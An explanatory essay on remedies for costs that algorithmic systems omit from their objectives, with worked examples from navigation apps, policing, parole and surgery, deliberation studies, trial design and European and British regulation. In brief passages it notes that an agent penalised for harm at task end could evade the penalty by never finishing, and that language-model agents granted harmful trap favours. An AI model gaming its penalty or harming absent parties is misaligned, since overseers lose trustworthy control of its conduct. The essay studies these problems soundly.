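Once an omitted cost is known, there are five ways to act on it. Designers can add it to the objective as a weighted term, or set a limit on it that the system may not exceed. An outside body can charge the operator for the harm. The system can refer a case to a person when its estimate of the harm from an action is uncertain, or the operator can decide not to automate the decision. The first three options internalise the cost, which means they make it count in the operator's or the system's decisions.

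| Remedy | What someone must know | Who must cooperate | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted term | How much harm each action does, and how that harm compares with the operator's gain | The operator | The weight is wrong, or the operator quietly lowers it |
| Limit | The level at which the harm becomes unacceptable | The operator, and someone who can check | Harm below the limit costs the operator nothing |
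| Charge | How much harm the operator did, and its cost per unit | A body with the power to collect | The operator hides the harm or does not mind paying |
| Referral to a person | Which cases are uncertain | Staff with the time and information to decide | The system is confidently wrong, or staff approve everything |
| No automation | That no available version of the system is acceptable | Whoever could buy or build it | People leave out the same cost when they decide |

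### The price of a wrong weight

Nobody will know the right weight exactly, so an operator needs to know how much harm a wrong weight does. Suppose the operator gains 10x − x²/2 from x units of an activity, such as sending cars down a side street, and each unit costs other people 4. If the operator puts a weight of w on each unit, it maximises 10x − x²/2 − wx and chooses x = 10 − w.

| Weight on harm | Units chosen | Operator's gain | Others' loss | Total value |
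|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 | 48 | 32 | 16 |
| 4 | 6 | 42 | 24 | 18 |
| 6 | 4 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| 8 | 2 | 18 | 8 | 10 |

Ignoring the harm leaves the total 8 short of the best possible. A weight of 2 is half the true cost, but it cuts the shortfall to 2. Halving the error in the weight quarters the shortfall, as in Kulynych and colleagues' square law, which holds exactly here because the gain is quadratic. Any weight between 0 and 8 does better than leaving the harm out.

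The operator also loses little from the first reductions. Going from 10 units to 8 loses it 2 and spares other people 8, while going from 8 to 6 loses it 6 and spares them another 8. An operator that would never accept the full weight might therefore accept half of it.

These results assume the operator has found everyone the activity harms. In the navigation example with homes on both roads, counting the residents of only one road was worse than counting no residents.

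### When a limit beats a charge

If the operator refuses to add the term, a regulator can get the same result with a charge or a limit. With a charge of 4 per unit, the operator's best choice is 6 units, and it pays 24 out of its gain of 42. With a limit of 6 units, it makes the same choice but keeps the whole 42. The total value is 18 either way, but the people harmed are better off under the charge if they receive the money.

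*Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) showed that prices and quantity limits stop being equivalent when the regulator is unsure what the operator gains. Suppose the gain is 12x − x²/2 in half of all cities and 8x − x²/2 in the rest, and the regulator must set a single rule without knowing which gain applies in which city. The table gives the average total value for two kinds of harm.

| Harm to other people | Charge of 4 per unit | Limit of 6 units |
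|---|---|---|
| 4 for every unit | 20 | 18 |
| None up to 5 units, then 2(x − 5)² | 35 | 40 |

Operators facing the charge choose 8 units in the first kind of city and 4 in the second. If every unit does the same harm, those are the right amounts, because the charge equals the harm and each operator knows its own gain. The limit keeps every operator at 6 units, which is too few in the first kind of city and too many in the second.

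In the second row, 6 units cause a harm of 2, but 8 units cause a harm of 18. The charge lets some cities reach 8 and discourages others from adding a fifth unit that would harm nobody. Even the best single charge, about 4.67, gives an average of only 35.7.

A limit is better than a charge when the harm from one more unit rises faster than the operator's gain from it falls. Above 5 units in the second row, the harm from each extra unit rises by 4 while the gain falls by 1. Weitzman's examples include the level of pollution at which a river becomes unfit for swimming. On a road, a charge suits the steady noise from each passing car, while a limit suits a queue that could grow long enough to block ambulances.

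Other facts can tip the choice:

- A charge gains ground when there are many independent operators, because those that can cut back most cheaply will cut back most.
- A limit gains ground when the activity is most valuable to the operator at the moments when it is most harmful. If a shortcut past a school saves drivers the most time just as lessons end, many will pay the charge and drive past the children.
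- A pass-or-fail check can be much easier than measuring an amount. Weitzman mentions open-pit mines, where inspectors can see whether a firm has installed the required equipment but can hardly measure what seeps into the ground.

*Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) extends the rule to jurisdictions whose pollution harms one another. Each jurisdiction should still choose by the same rule if their uncertainties are independent. Towns that divert through traffic onto their neighbours are in roughly the same position as these jurisdictions.

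Also, a charge works only if the operator minds paying. A navigation company would, but a police department would pay for each mistaken stop with taxpayers' money, some of it from the people it had stopped. A limit or a change to the objective itself will probably work better for the police.

### Software that counts its effects on others

Computer scientists have tried to build the weighted term into software agents that learn by trial and error. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a 2019 method by Krakovna and colleagues that penalises an agent for making states unreachable, as a robot does when it breaks a vase it can't mend. The penalty covers lasting changes of any kind, so designers don't have to list who might suffer, but the agent also avoids lasting changes that everyone would welcome.

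In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) count the effects on other people or agents directly. When their agent finishes its task, it receives an extra reward that depends on how well others can do from the situation it leaves behind. "Caring coefficients" set how much weight it gives to its own reward and to theirs. They tested this in a simple grid world where a workshop has only one key, so where one agent leaves the key affects whoever comes next.

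The extra reward has several versions. One uses the average result for others across everything the agent thinks they might want. Another uses the worst case. A third gives no credit for leaving others better off than they were at the start, so the agent gains by avoiding harm but not by helping.

Because this design penalizes harm when the task ends, an agent that has done harm may avoid the penalty by never finishing. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this can't happen if every step gives the agent a negative reward, future rewards count as much as present ones, and the agent is able to finish.

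They also assume that the agent has reasonable probabilities for what other people want. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) avoids modelling other people's goals by having the agent assume those people value the kinds of things it values. This assumption would fail badly in a navigation app, which would treat residents as if they wanted faster traffic.

Penalising agents for harming others can also make them less helpful. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents asked each other for favours, some of which were traps that could harm a team that wasn't present. Penalising that harm cut its rate among the trap favours from 43.9% to 24.1%. But the agents also granted fewer favours overall, 70.5% instead of 77.5%, and the success rate of the agents asking for help fell by the same amount. Telling agents about the errors their earlier actions had caused seemed instead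 to help them find safer ways to grant favours.

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) listed two gaps in this research that matter for the systems here. Existing methods dealt with one agent at a time, but some harms, such as traffic congestion, come from many agents acting together. Some harms, including harms to health, also appear later, so a penalty based on what the agent can observe at the time would miss a cancer that returns three years after surgery.

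### Referring uncertain cases to people

When a system doesn't know how much harm an action would do, using the worst-case reward is one way to make it careful, but it can make the system too careful. Suppose a detour saves drivers £500 a day and usually costs residents £100, but one day in five an event on the street raises that cost to £1,500. The average cost to residents is £380, so using the detour every day yields an average net benefit of £120 a day. An app that optimized only for the worst case would never use it.

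Asking someone is better than either. If a council officer can find out for £100 whether there is an event, the app uses the detour only on the four days out of five with no event and gains £400 each time. That averages £320 a day, or £220 after paying the officer.

The advantage depends on how reliably the officer spots events. If she misses half of them, the average falls to £120, and the council gains nothing by employing her. Staff who see hundreds of referrals a day may well miss more than half. The app must also ask her at the right times, and an app that doesn't account for street events won't register any uncertainty about them.

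### Ignorance, error and short-term priorities

The right remedy depends partly on why the objective left the cost out. *Rethinking Optimization* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2025) distinguishes three causes and matches a remedy to each.

Nokhiz and colleagues consider a company that gives employees fixed time slots at the water cooler to cut waiting. They attribute the policy to ignorance, since the managers don't realise that chatting there builds trust and spreads ideas. They would add a term to the objective for the costs and benefits of contact between each pair of employees, then monitor satisfaction and output and adjust the term.

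Their example of error is a hiring program trained on past decisions that were wrongly assumed to be unbiased. In this case they prefer a limit, modelled on a US guideline that flags possible bias when one group's hiring rate is below 80% of the highest group's. If the program selects 20% of applicants from the most successful group, it must select at least 16% from every other group. The limit restricts how much harm the biased data can cause, though it doesn't correct the data.

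The third cause is a focus on short-term gains. A company that maximises quarterly sales through heavy discounts may teach customers to stockpile and wait for the next sale. Nokhiz and colleagues add a measure of social welfare to the objective. This measure counts the company's profit, the customers' benefit and the harm to others, and the company can total it over a longer period.

This last match seems the weakest, because the company chooses the weight on social welfare, and a company that cares only about this quarter will choose a small one. Korinek and Balwit's indifferent Mark had the same problem and needed outside pressure. A charge or a legal limit would suit both cases better.

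Nokhiz and colleagues use their examples as illustrations and don't test whether the remedies work. They also concede that people may classify the same case differently. A surgical robot maker that measures success at 30 days might not know about late harms, might wrongly assume that early results predict them, or might want to sell robots before the late results arrive. Evidence about late harms would help in the first two cases, but the third needs a rule.

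### Where weights come from

Cost-benefit analysis assigns a monetary value to each harm, which makes harms easy to compare with an operator's budget. Chalfin and colleagues, for example, compared the cost of extra police officers with the value of the lives saved. The method works best where researchers have already estimated the harm, but Manski and Nagin knew of no estimate for an innocent person's experience of being stopped. Valuations based on what people would pay also give richer people more influence.

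Another way is to ask people which outcomes they prefer and work out the weight their answers imply. *Learning to Be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California, which represents people who can't afford a lawyer. Clients who miss a court date risk arrest and weeks or months in jail, so the office might offer some of them free rides to court.

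Allocating rides to get the most extra court appearances for the money tends to favor clients who live near the courthouse, because their rides cost less. The county's Vietnamese residents tend to live farther away. Using records from 22,283 cases, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues estimated that allocating an $80,000 budget this way would mean spending $7.40 per white client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client. They assumed that a ride costs $5 a mile and that everyone who gets one appears in court.

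Their objective adds a penalty for unequal spending:

value = benefit from appearances − λ × (gap between each group's average spending and the overall average, added up over groups)

If an appearance is worth 1 and λ is 0.004, each dollar of gap for a group counts as much as losing four appearances per 1,000 clients. Few officials could name such a number directly, but they could compare pairs of realistic outcomes and say which they prefer, and an analyst could find the λ that best fits their choices. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, then finds the best allocation of rides within the budget.

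Chohlas-Wood and colleagues asked 136 Americans a simpler version of the questions. They described a place with equal numbers of Black and white residents, where the Black residents lived farther from court, and asked how to divide the rides. The vast majority would accept fewer court appearances overall so that more rides went to Black clients. Democrats and Republicans on average both gave Black clients about half the rides, but opinions varied widely within each party. An operator that adopts the average answer will therefore use a weight that many people reject.

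The office would also have to learn whom a ride helps. In a simulation with 1,000 clients, repeated 2,000 times, it could offer each client a ride, a transit voucher or nothing, with an average budget of $5 per person. The two best methods adjusted their offers as results came in. They did better than a randomised trial during the experiment and ended with better rules for future clients. Under one of them, spending on Vietnamese clients was $3.36 below the average with no penalty and $2.21 below it with a penalty weight λ of 0.004, which reduced the gap by about a third.

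These gains are simulated. The office would need legal advice before using the penalty, because in some contexts US law forbids aiming for parity between protected groups.

People can also state limits instead of weights. In *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (2019), participants look at pairs of individuals and say, for example, that a fair system must treat both alike, or must treat one at least as well as the other. The algorithm then makes the most accurate predictions it can within those limits. Nobody has to assign a weight to unfairness, but the participants don't see how much each limit reduces accuracy.

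Surveys reach more people than meetings do, but they can't let respondents reject the question. *Stakeholder-in-the-Loop Fair Decisions* (2023) reports using crowdsourcing because workshops are hard to arrange and hold few people.

### Thirty people assess police AI

In *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*, Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026) brought together 15 police officers and staff, 11 community representatives and four academics for a one-day workshop in the UK on 13 uses of AI, with a focus on racial bias. Participants worked in six mixed groups, which the organisers reshuffled at midday. For each use, they read a sheet with a real example, its aims and its known risks.

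The groups then marked the use green (deploy with minimal checks), amber (deploy only in specific contexts with rigorous checks) or red (do not deploy), and wrote down their reasons. Not every group rated every use. The table shows how many groups gave each rating to six of the 13 uses.

| Use of AI | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping crime hot spots | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Live facial recognition | 0 | 3 | 0 |
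| Classifying and summarising incident reports | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Predicting who will become a victim | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Advising whether to continue an investigation | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Predicting who will reoffend | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Jorgensen and colleagues say the last three were rejected outright, but only reoffending scores got a red from every group that rated them. Participants objected to the idea itself and asked whether a score would prevent any reoffending. They were more interested in what would help a person avoid reoffending, such as housing or a job. Louisiana's TIGER had a similar purpose before the state began using it in parole decisions.

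Participants viewed hot spot maps more favorably than one might expect from the research on feedback loops. They accepted the aim of planning where officers go, but they objected to using arrest data as the label and wanted an objective other than more arrests, which they said were not a worthy goal in themselves.

They would allow live facial recognition, which compares passing faces with a list of wanted people, against serious crime but not against minor offences such as cannabis use. They also wanted the list checked for bias in who was on it. Conditions like these protect people only if someone keeps testing whether the police meet them. In March 2026, after the workshop, Essex Police paused its use of the technology because a study it had commissioned found that the system performed significantly differently for Black people.

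Deliberation produced limits, conditions and better questions, but no weights, so a police chief can't learn from it how many mistaken stops to accept for each burglary prevented.

The ratings also depend heavily on who took part. The organisers recruited mostly through a police programme on racial disparities, so people who refuse to work with the police were absent, and one participant said young people were missing too. Some community representatives needed encouragement to speak at first, while police who knew no more about AI did not. Jorgensen and colleagues say that citing their work in support of a technology, or as proof that communities have been consulted, would be a misuse of it.

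### Costs that people refuse to trade

Nokhiz and colleagues ask how anyone should decide between an hour's delay to a road-building project and the loss of a household's home. They admit that their framework can't answer this question and only ensures that somebody asks it. Some people will object to assigning any finite weight to the loss, because they think a family's home should never be weighed against an hour of construction. Thacher makes a similar objection to adding up costs and benefits in policing.

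Others will say that the target is the wrong thing to fix. The ride programme in Santa Clara helps people avoid jail for missing court, but the county's judges could instead stop jailing people for that reason, an alternative that Chohlas-Wood and colleagues mention themselves. A carefully weighted allocation of rides might even make the jailing seem more acceptable, because the programme would appear to have dealt with the problem.

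Chohlas-Wood and colleagues reply to people who prefer fixed rules that rules also make trade-offs, but without stating them. For example, requiring equal error rates across groups determines how many court appearances to give up for equality, and that number may be one that nobody involved would choose. The same was true of innocent stops and parole cut-offs. In the side-street example, an operator that refuses to put a weight on residents' loss and sends 10 units of traffic is in effect giving that loss a weight of zero.

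This is a good answer to an operator that wants to keep its system running without stating the weights, but a much weaker one to someone who wants the system shut down. That person's position is already explicit (in the example, zero units and a weight of at least 10), and they can defend it on grounds of rights without doing the calculation. An absolute limit can also go into the objective unchanged. A city can ban its patrol software from ever using arrest data and still use weights to decide how many officers to send to each street.

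## Testing an objective before and after deployment

Any weight or limit on an omitted cost depends on a guess about how much harm the system will do, and to whom. An operator can test that guess in seven steps:

1. Write down the target and whom it omits.
2. Check that the label measures the right thing.
3. Simulate the system.
4. Run it on real cases without acting on its output.
5. Introduce it area by area, in random order.
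6. Track outcomes for people who don't use it.
7. Stop it if the results cross a limit fixed beforehand.

The first four steps do not affect the public. The operator has to plan the last two before it starts the fifth, because nobody can later count the cars that used a side street before an app was introduced.

### Writing down the target

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document for the first step, called a Reward Report. The report's six sections cover the system's basic details, purpose, surrounding people and institutions, engineering, test results and maintenance. Designers list the measures in the objective separately from the "oversight metrics" they monitor but leave out of it, and explain why they left them out. They also name anyone the system deals with whose interests they don't intend to consider.

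Part of a report on a navigation app might look like this:

| Entry | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Performance metric | Minutes saved per trip by users |
| Oversight metric | Cars per hour on residential streets, left out because the app sees only its own users |
| Interests not considered | Residents, pedestrians and drivers without the app |
| Known failure | Too many users sent down the same street |
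| Next review | In three months |
| Trigger for an earlier review | Traffic on any residential street rises by 20%, or a residents' group demands an audit |

A changelog records every later change and the reason for it. One might have helped in Bristol, where reviewers could not find the code behind children's risk scores.

The published examples of Reward Reports are demonstrations by the researchers. The main one covers BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022, and Meta's designers helped with it. It includes a question about which outputs, if any, would make the designers take the chatbot offline. Another example covers Project Flow, a traffic-control system. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) describes certification of deployed systems as the long-term goal. None of this shows that an operator would change its objective after completing a report, and a company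 could complete one correctly by stating that it had not considered residents.

### Questions about the label

For the second step, *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) borrows the concept of validity from social science, where a measure is valid if it closely reflects what its designers intend to measure. The paper sketches questions for everyone involved in adopting a predictive tool, including managers, frontline staff and community members.

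The most useful question for decision-makers is what they would ask an oracle who knew the future. A parole board might ask, "Will this man hurt anyone in the next three years if we release him?" The board then compares that question with the outcomes in its data, such as rearrest for violence. It considers which groups the two are most likely to differ for, whether it can observe the outcome under either decision, and whether the decision itself changes the outcome. Later questions cover the choice of inputs, the differences between past and future cases, and the benefits the board expects.

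The board can also check a label against a second measure. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decides which reports of abuse to investigate with the help of a tool that predicts whether a child will go into foster care. In a study that Coston and colleagues cite, the tool's scores also identified children at higher risk of hospital treatment for injuries. That is some evidence that the scores reflect harm to children as well as caseworkers' habits. But a second measure may have the same faults as the first. Reconviction would be a poor check on rearrest, for example, because both usually start with the police.

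Coston and colleagues illustrate their questions with hypothetical answers about child welfare, and say that practitioners still need to help develop the details. They also say that validity alone can't justify using a tool. Their questions would reveal a goal that the label misses, but only if somebody had listed it, so a parole board that never thought of prisoners' families could answer every question without mentioning them.

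Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, are more sceptical. They consider systems that use machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then make a decision about that person on the basis of the prediction. This includes parole scores but not patrol maps, navigation apps or surgical robots. They argue that such systems are illegitimate by default unless the developer shows how they avoid seven flaws:

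- Accurate predictions may not lead to good decisions.
- The label may not match the real goal.
- The training data may not match the place of use.
- Social outcomes are hard to predict.
- Performance may differ between groups.
- People may have no way to contest a decision.
- People may change their behaviour to suit the score.

The team turned these into 27 questions for campaigners and developers, according to its article *AI cannot predict the future*.

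The third flaw is easy to miss. The developers of the Public Safety Assessment, the score tested in Dane County, built it using data from 300 US jurisdictions. In some of the places that adopted it, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in those data. Suppose the rate is 10% in the data and 1% locally, and nothing else differs. A score that corresponded to a 20% risk in the data would correspond to about 2% locally, so a court that kept the original cut-off would detain far too many people.

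Wang and colleagues applied their critique to eight systems, including COMPAS, and found all seven flaws in every one. Some of the evidence was partial or circumstantial, and they chose the eight from 47 candidates for their impact, so the result doesn't prove that every such system has every flaw. They have a good case for making developers prove their claims, but judges and parole boards share some of these flaws, so an operator still has to compare the tool with what staff do now.

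### Rehearsals

Simulation is an easy way to reject a bad objective. The operator should measure the omitted costs as well as the target, and vary the least certain assumptions, such as the single reporting rate in the Baltimore simulation. The operator should also test more powerful optimisers, since the ramp simulation went wrong only with larger neural networks. A system that passes may still fail outside the simulator, because the simulator includes only the harms its builders thought of.

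In a silent run, the system makes predictions about real cases, but staff never see them. The operator stores each prediction, waits for the outcome and compares the two. Staff can't react to a prediction they haven't seen, so it can't cause or prevent the outcome it forecasts.

Wang and colleagues describe a case where this could have helped. In 2017 Epic, a US health technology company, released a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the tool. A 2021 study found an AUC of only 0.63. A hospital that had first run the tool silently on its own patients would have had a good chance of discovering this before any doctor relied on the tool.

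The silent run has to flag enough people to measure the model's precision reliably. Suppose 75% of the people a police model flags will offend. If the run flags 100 people, the measured precision will usually fall between about 66% and 84%. In the earlier calculation, where contact prevented a fifth of offences costing £5,000 each, that range gives a break-even cost per innocent person of about £2,000 to £5,000. With 400 people flagged, the break-even range narrows to about £2,400 to £3,800.

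The outcomes in a silent run still depend on existing decisions, such as where officers patrol and whom courts release. The run also can't show what staff will do with the predictions or whether acting on them helps anyone.

### Sixty users and forty other drivers

Answering those questions requires a trial, and its result depends heavily on whom the operator compares. Suppose a town has 100 drivers and 60 of them start using a navigation app. Each user saves 3 minutes a day, but the extra traffic delays each of the other 40 drivers by 5 minutes. The users save 60 × 3 = 180 minutes and the others lose 40 × 5 = 200, so the town loses 20 minutes a day.

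| Comparison | Apparent effect per driver |
|---|---|
| Users before and after | 3 minutes saved |
| Users and other drivers in the same town, afterwards | 8 minutes saved |
| The whole town and a similar town without the app | 0.2 minutes lost |

The second comparison assumes that both groups had equal journey times before the app arrived. It gives the most misleading answer because it adds the other drivers' loss to the users' gain. Choosing the 60 users at random would not fix this, though many people would then accept the comparison as a proper experiment. Google's researchers avoided this kind of error by changing the routing for whole cities at a time.

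The area must also be large enough to contain the harm. Suppose the comparison town is next door, and traffic diverted by the app delays each of that town's 100 drivers by 1 minute. The two towns together now lose 120 minutes a day, but drivers in the town with the app lose 0.2 minutes each and drivers next door lose 1. The comparison would therefore wrongly show the app saving 0.8 minutes per driver. Patrol trials have the same problem if burglars move to the next district.

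An operator with 12 well-separated towns could introduce the system in three of them every two months, in random order, and compare them with the towns still waiting. The random order stops the operator from starting where it expects the best results, and comparing towns in the same month removes the effect of the seasons.

Testing by area requires many more people than testing individuals. People in one town share the same roads and weather, so their results tend to be similar. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of people in the trial by

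1 + (m − 1)r

where m is the number of people per area and r is the correlation between people in the same area. With 20 areas of 500 people and a correlation of only 0.02, the divisor is about 11, and 10,000 people provide as much information as about 910 independent ones. Spreading the same 10,000 over 40 areas of 250 raises that to about 1,670, so it helps more to add areas than to add people within them.

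Staggered introduction suits harms that appear quickly, because once every area has the system, none is left for comparison. To detect slower harms, a group of hospitals testing a robot for cancer surgery would have to keep some hospitals without it for years or assign individual patients at random.

The College of Policing's *Impact evaluation* (2025), guidance for British forces that want to extend their use of an AI tool, also calls a randomised trial the most robust method. If a trial isn't feasible, the College suggests comparing changes in two groups. For example, if burglaries fall from 100 to 80 in an area with the tool and from 100 to 90 in one without it, the estimate is that the tool prevented 10 burglaries. This is correct only if burglaries would have fallen equally in both areas without the tool.

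The College also advises forces to find out what officers do with the time a tool saves, which is a sensible way to look for omitted costs. If software that writes up case files frees 1,000 hours and officers spend them on street searches, the harm to innocent people who are searched will not appear in any measure of how well the software writes.

### Outcomes for other people, and a rule for stopping

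An operator's records mostly describe its users or the people it makes decisions about. Information about everyone else usually has to come from another source.

| System | What to assign at random | Outcome for people who aren't users | Possible source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol direction | Police district | Stops that find nothing, and crimes victims don't report | Survey of residents |
| Parole scoring | Panel of board members | Income and housing of prisoners' households | Benefit and housing records |
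| Forecasting | Regions where the forecast is published | Losses among people who never read it | Regulator |
| Surgical robot | Hospital | Health of refused patients, and waiting times | Death and cancer registers |
| Navigation app | Town and its neighbours | Crashes, noise and journey times of other drivers | Road sensors and crash reports |

Some of these trials would be hard to arrange. For example, a forecast published in only half the country may still reach people in the other half.

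Before the trial starts, the operator should write down which results would end it and who can give the order. Reward Reports have an entry for events that trigger a review, such as a measure crossing a safety threshold or an audit demand from a group with the power to make one. A review doesn't itself stop the trial, so the operator has to add what happens next. Someone outside the project team should have the power to stop the trial, because the team has an obvious reason to wait for more data.

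Frequent checks need a stricter threshold. If an operator checks fresh data every month and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless system has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. Cutting the chance to about 0.4% per check brings the yearly figure to 5%, but real harm may continue longer before anyone acts. The better threshold depends on which mistake is worse. A false alarm about a traffic app slows some journeys, but a missed alarm about a surgical robot may cause deaths.

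Without a rule for when to stop using it, a system may stay in use until outsiders intervene. Epic stopped selling its one-size-fits-all sepsis tool only after the 2021 study and a series of news reports, according to Wang and colleagues. Oregon withdrew a child welfare tool after critics published evidence of racial bias in a similar tool in Allegheny County.

### What European and British rules examine

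Few legal duties in force in October 2026 require anything like the whole sequence, and most concern the person a system scores or treats.

| Rule | Status | What it examines | Costs to third parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on some crime predictions (AI Act, Article 5) | In force | Whether a prediction relies solely on profiling or personality | No |
| EU rights impact assessment (AI Act, Article 27) | From 2 December 2027 | Risks to the people a public body's system is likely to affect | Yes, if they affect fundamental rights |
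| Other EU duties for high-risk AI | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products | Accuracy, biased data, and risks to health, safety and rights | Partly |
| EU medical device rules | In force | Safety and performance, weighed against the patient's benefit | Physical safety only |
| UK equality and data protection law | In force | Discrimination and the use of personal data | Only in those respects |
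| PoliceAI testing | Programme began in 2026 | Accuracy, bias and usability | Left to chief officers |

Article 5 of the EU's 2024 AI Act bans AI systems that predict a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling them or assessing their personality traits and characteristics. The ban exempts systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in criminal activity, if that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the activity. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect in July. According to an independent guide of the same name, it rolled back nothing that was already in force.

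The word "solely" makes the ban narrow. A score that also uses facts linked to a crime may be lawful, though the Act classifies many such scores as high-risk. A system that ranks streets does not make predictions about particular people, so it probably falls outside both the ban and the high-risk list. The Act would then do little about the feedback loops in patrol data.

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties due in August 2026. Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. As adopted in 2024, these duties include managing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, checking data for bias, and achieving suitable accuracy. Developers of systems that keep learning must also limit feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

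Article 27 is the closest the EU AI Act comes to a test of who bears a system's harms. The official text, in SpringLex's *Article 27 Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* (2024), requires public bodies and private providers of public services to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they deploy it. They must identify the groups it is likely to affect, the specific risks to those groups, and what they will do if harm occurs. According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, they must also notify a supervisory authority of the results and update the assessment when circumstances change.

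A European prison service could therefore have to consider prisoners' families, whose right to family life could be affected. But it would not have to include any harm to them in its objective or run a trial. Article 27 also excludes AI used as a safety component in road traffic and AI embedded in products such as surgical robots. A commercial navigation app is unlikely to count as high-risk.

The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation covers surgical robots. Manufacturers must show that a device performs as intended and that its risks are acceptable given the benefit to the patient, and they must keep monitoring it after sale. The rules protect patients, staff and others from physical harm, such as a robot arm hitting a nurse, but they don't cover losses to trainees, people on the waiting list or patients refused surgery.

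### How PoliceAI says it will test tools

Britain, which is not bound by the AI Act, has taken a different approach to police AI. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) release *New AI centre to free up frontline time, speed up justice* (2026) announced the launch of PoliceAI on 10 June. The centre has about 50 staff and £75 million of government money over three years to find, test and roll out tools for the 43 forces in England and Wales.

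*Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), a Home Office factsheet, describes an AI Lab that will assess commercial and open-source models, compare their accuracy and bias, and run a "sandbox" where forces can try a model on data before using it in operations. These tests correspond to the early steps of the sequence. A public register will list what each tool does, its risks and how the force reduces them. The NPCC expects a first version in autumn 2026.

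Chief officers, not the centre, will make the ethical judgement about whether their forces should use a tool, and they must comply with equality and data protection law. A chief officer could learn from the AI Lab that a patrol forecast is accurate and no more biased than its rivals without learning how many innocent people the patrols will stop.

In *Police use of AI*, written for the civil liberties group Liberty, Cardoso (2026) argues that PoliceAI needs the power to regulate. She cites Avon and Somerset Police, which said it had an ethics group to review its AI systems. A 2023 records request showed that the group had never met. The force said this was because no model had raised potential ethical issues, but that left the force to decide whether anyone should examine its own models. Liberty wants mandatory independent testing before deployment, continuous monitoring afterwards, and a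 ban on systems that prove unsafe or discriminatory.

PoliceAI's first projects are mostly office and investigative tools rather than crime forecasts, but they can harm third parties too. A summary of a suspect's phone messages saves a detective hours, but it harms the suspect if it leaves out the message that clears him. According to Science & Technology in Policing's *Launch of PoliceAI* (2026), up to ten forces will pilot tools that sort and summarise digital evidence during 2026–27, and all forces will get them in 2027. The announcement doesn't specify any pilot result that would stop the national roll-out.
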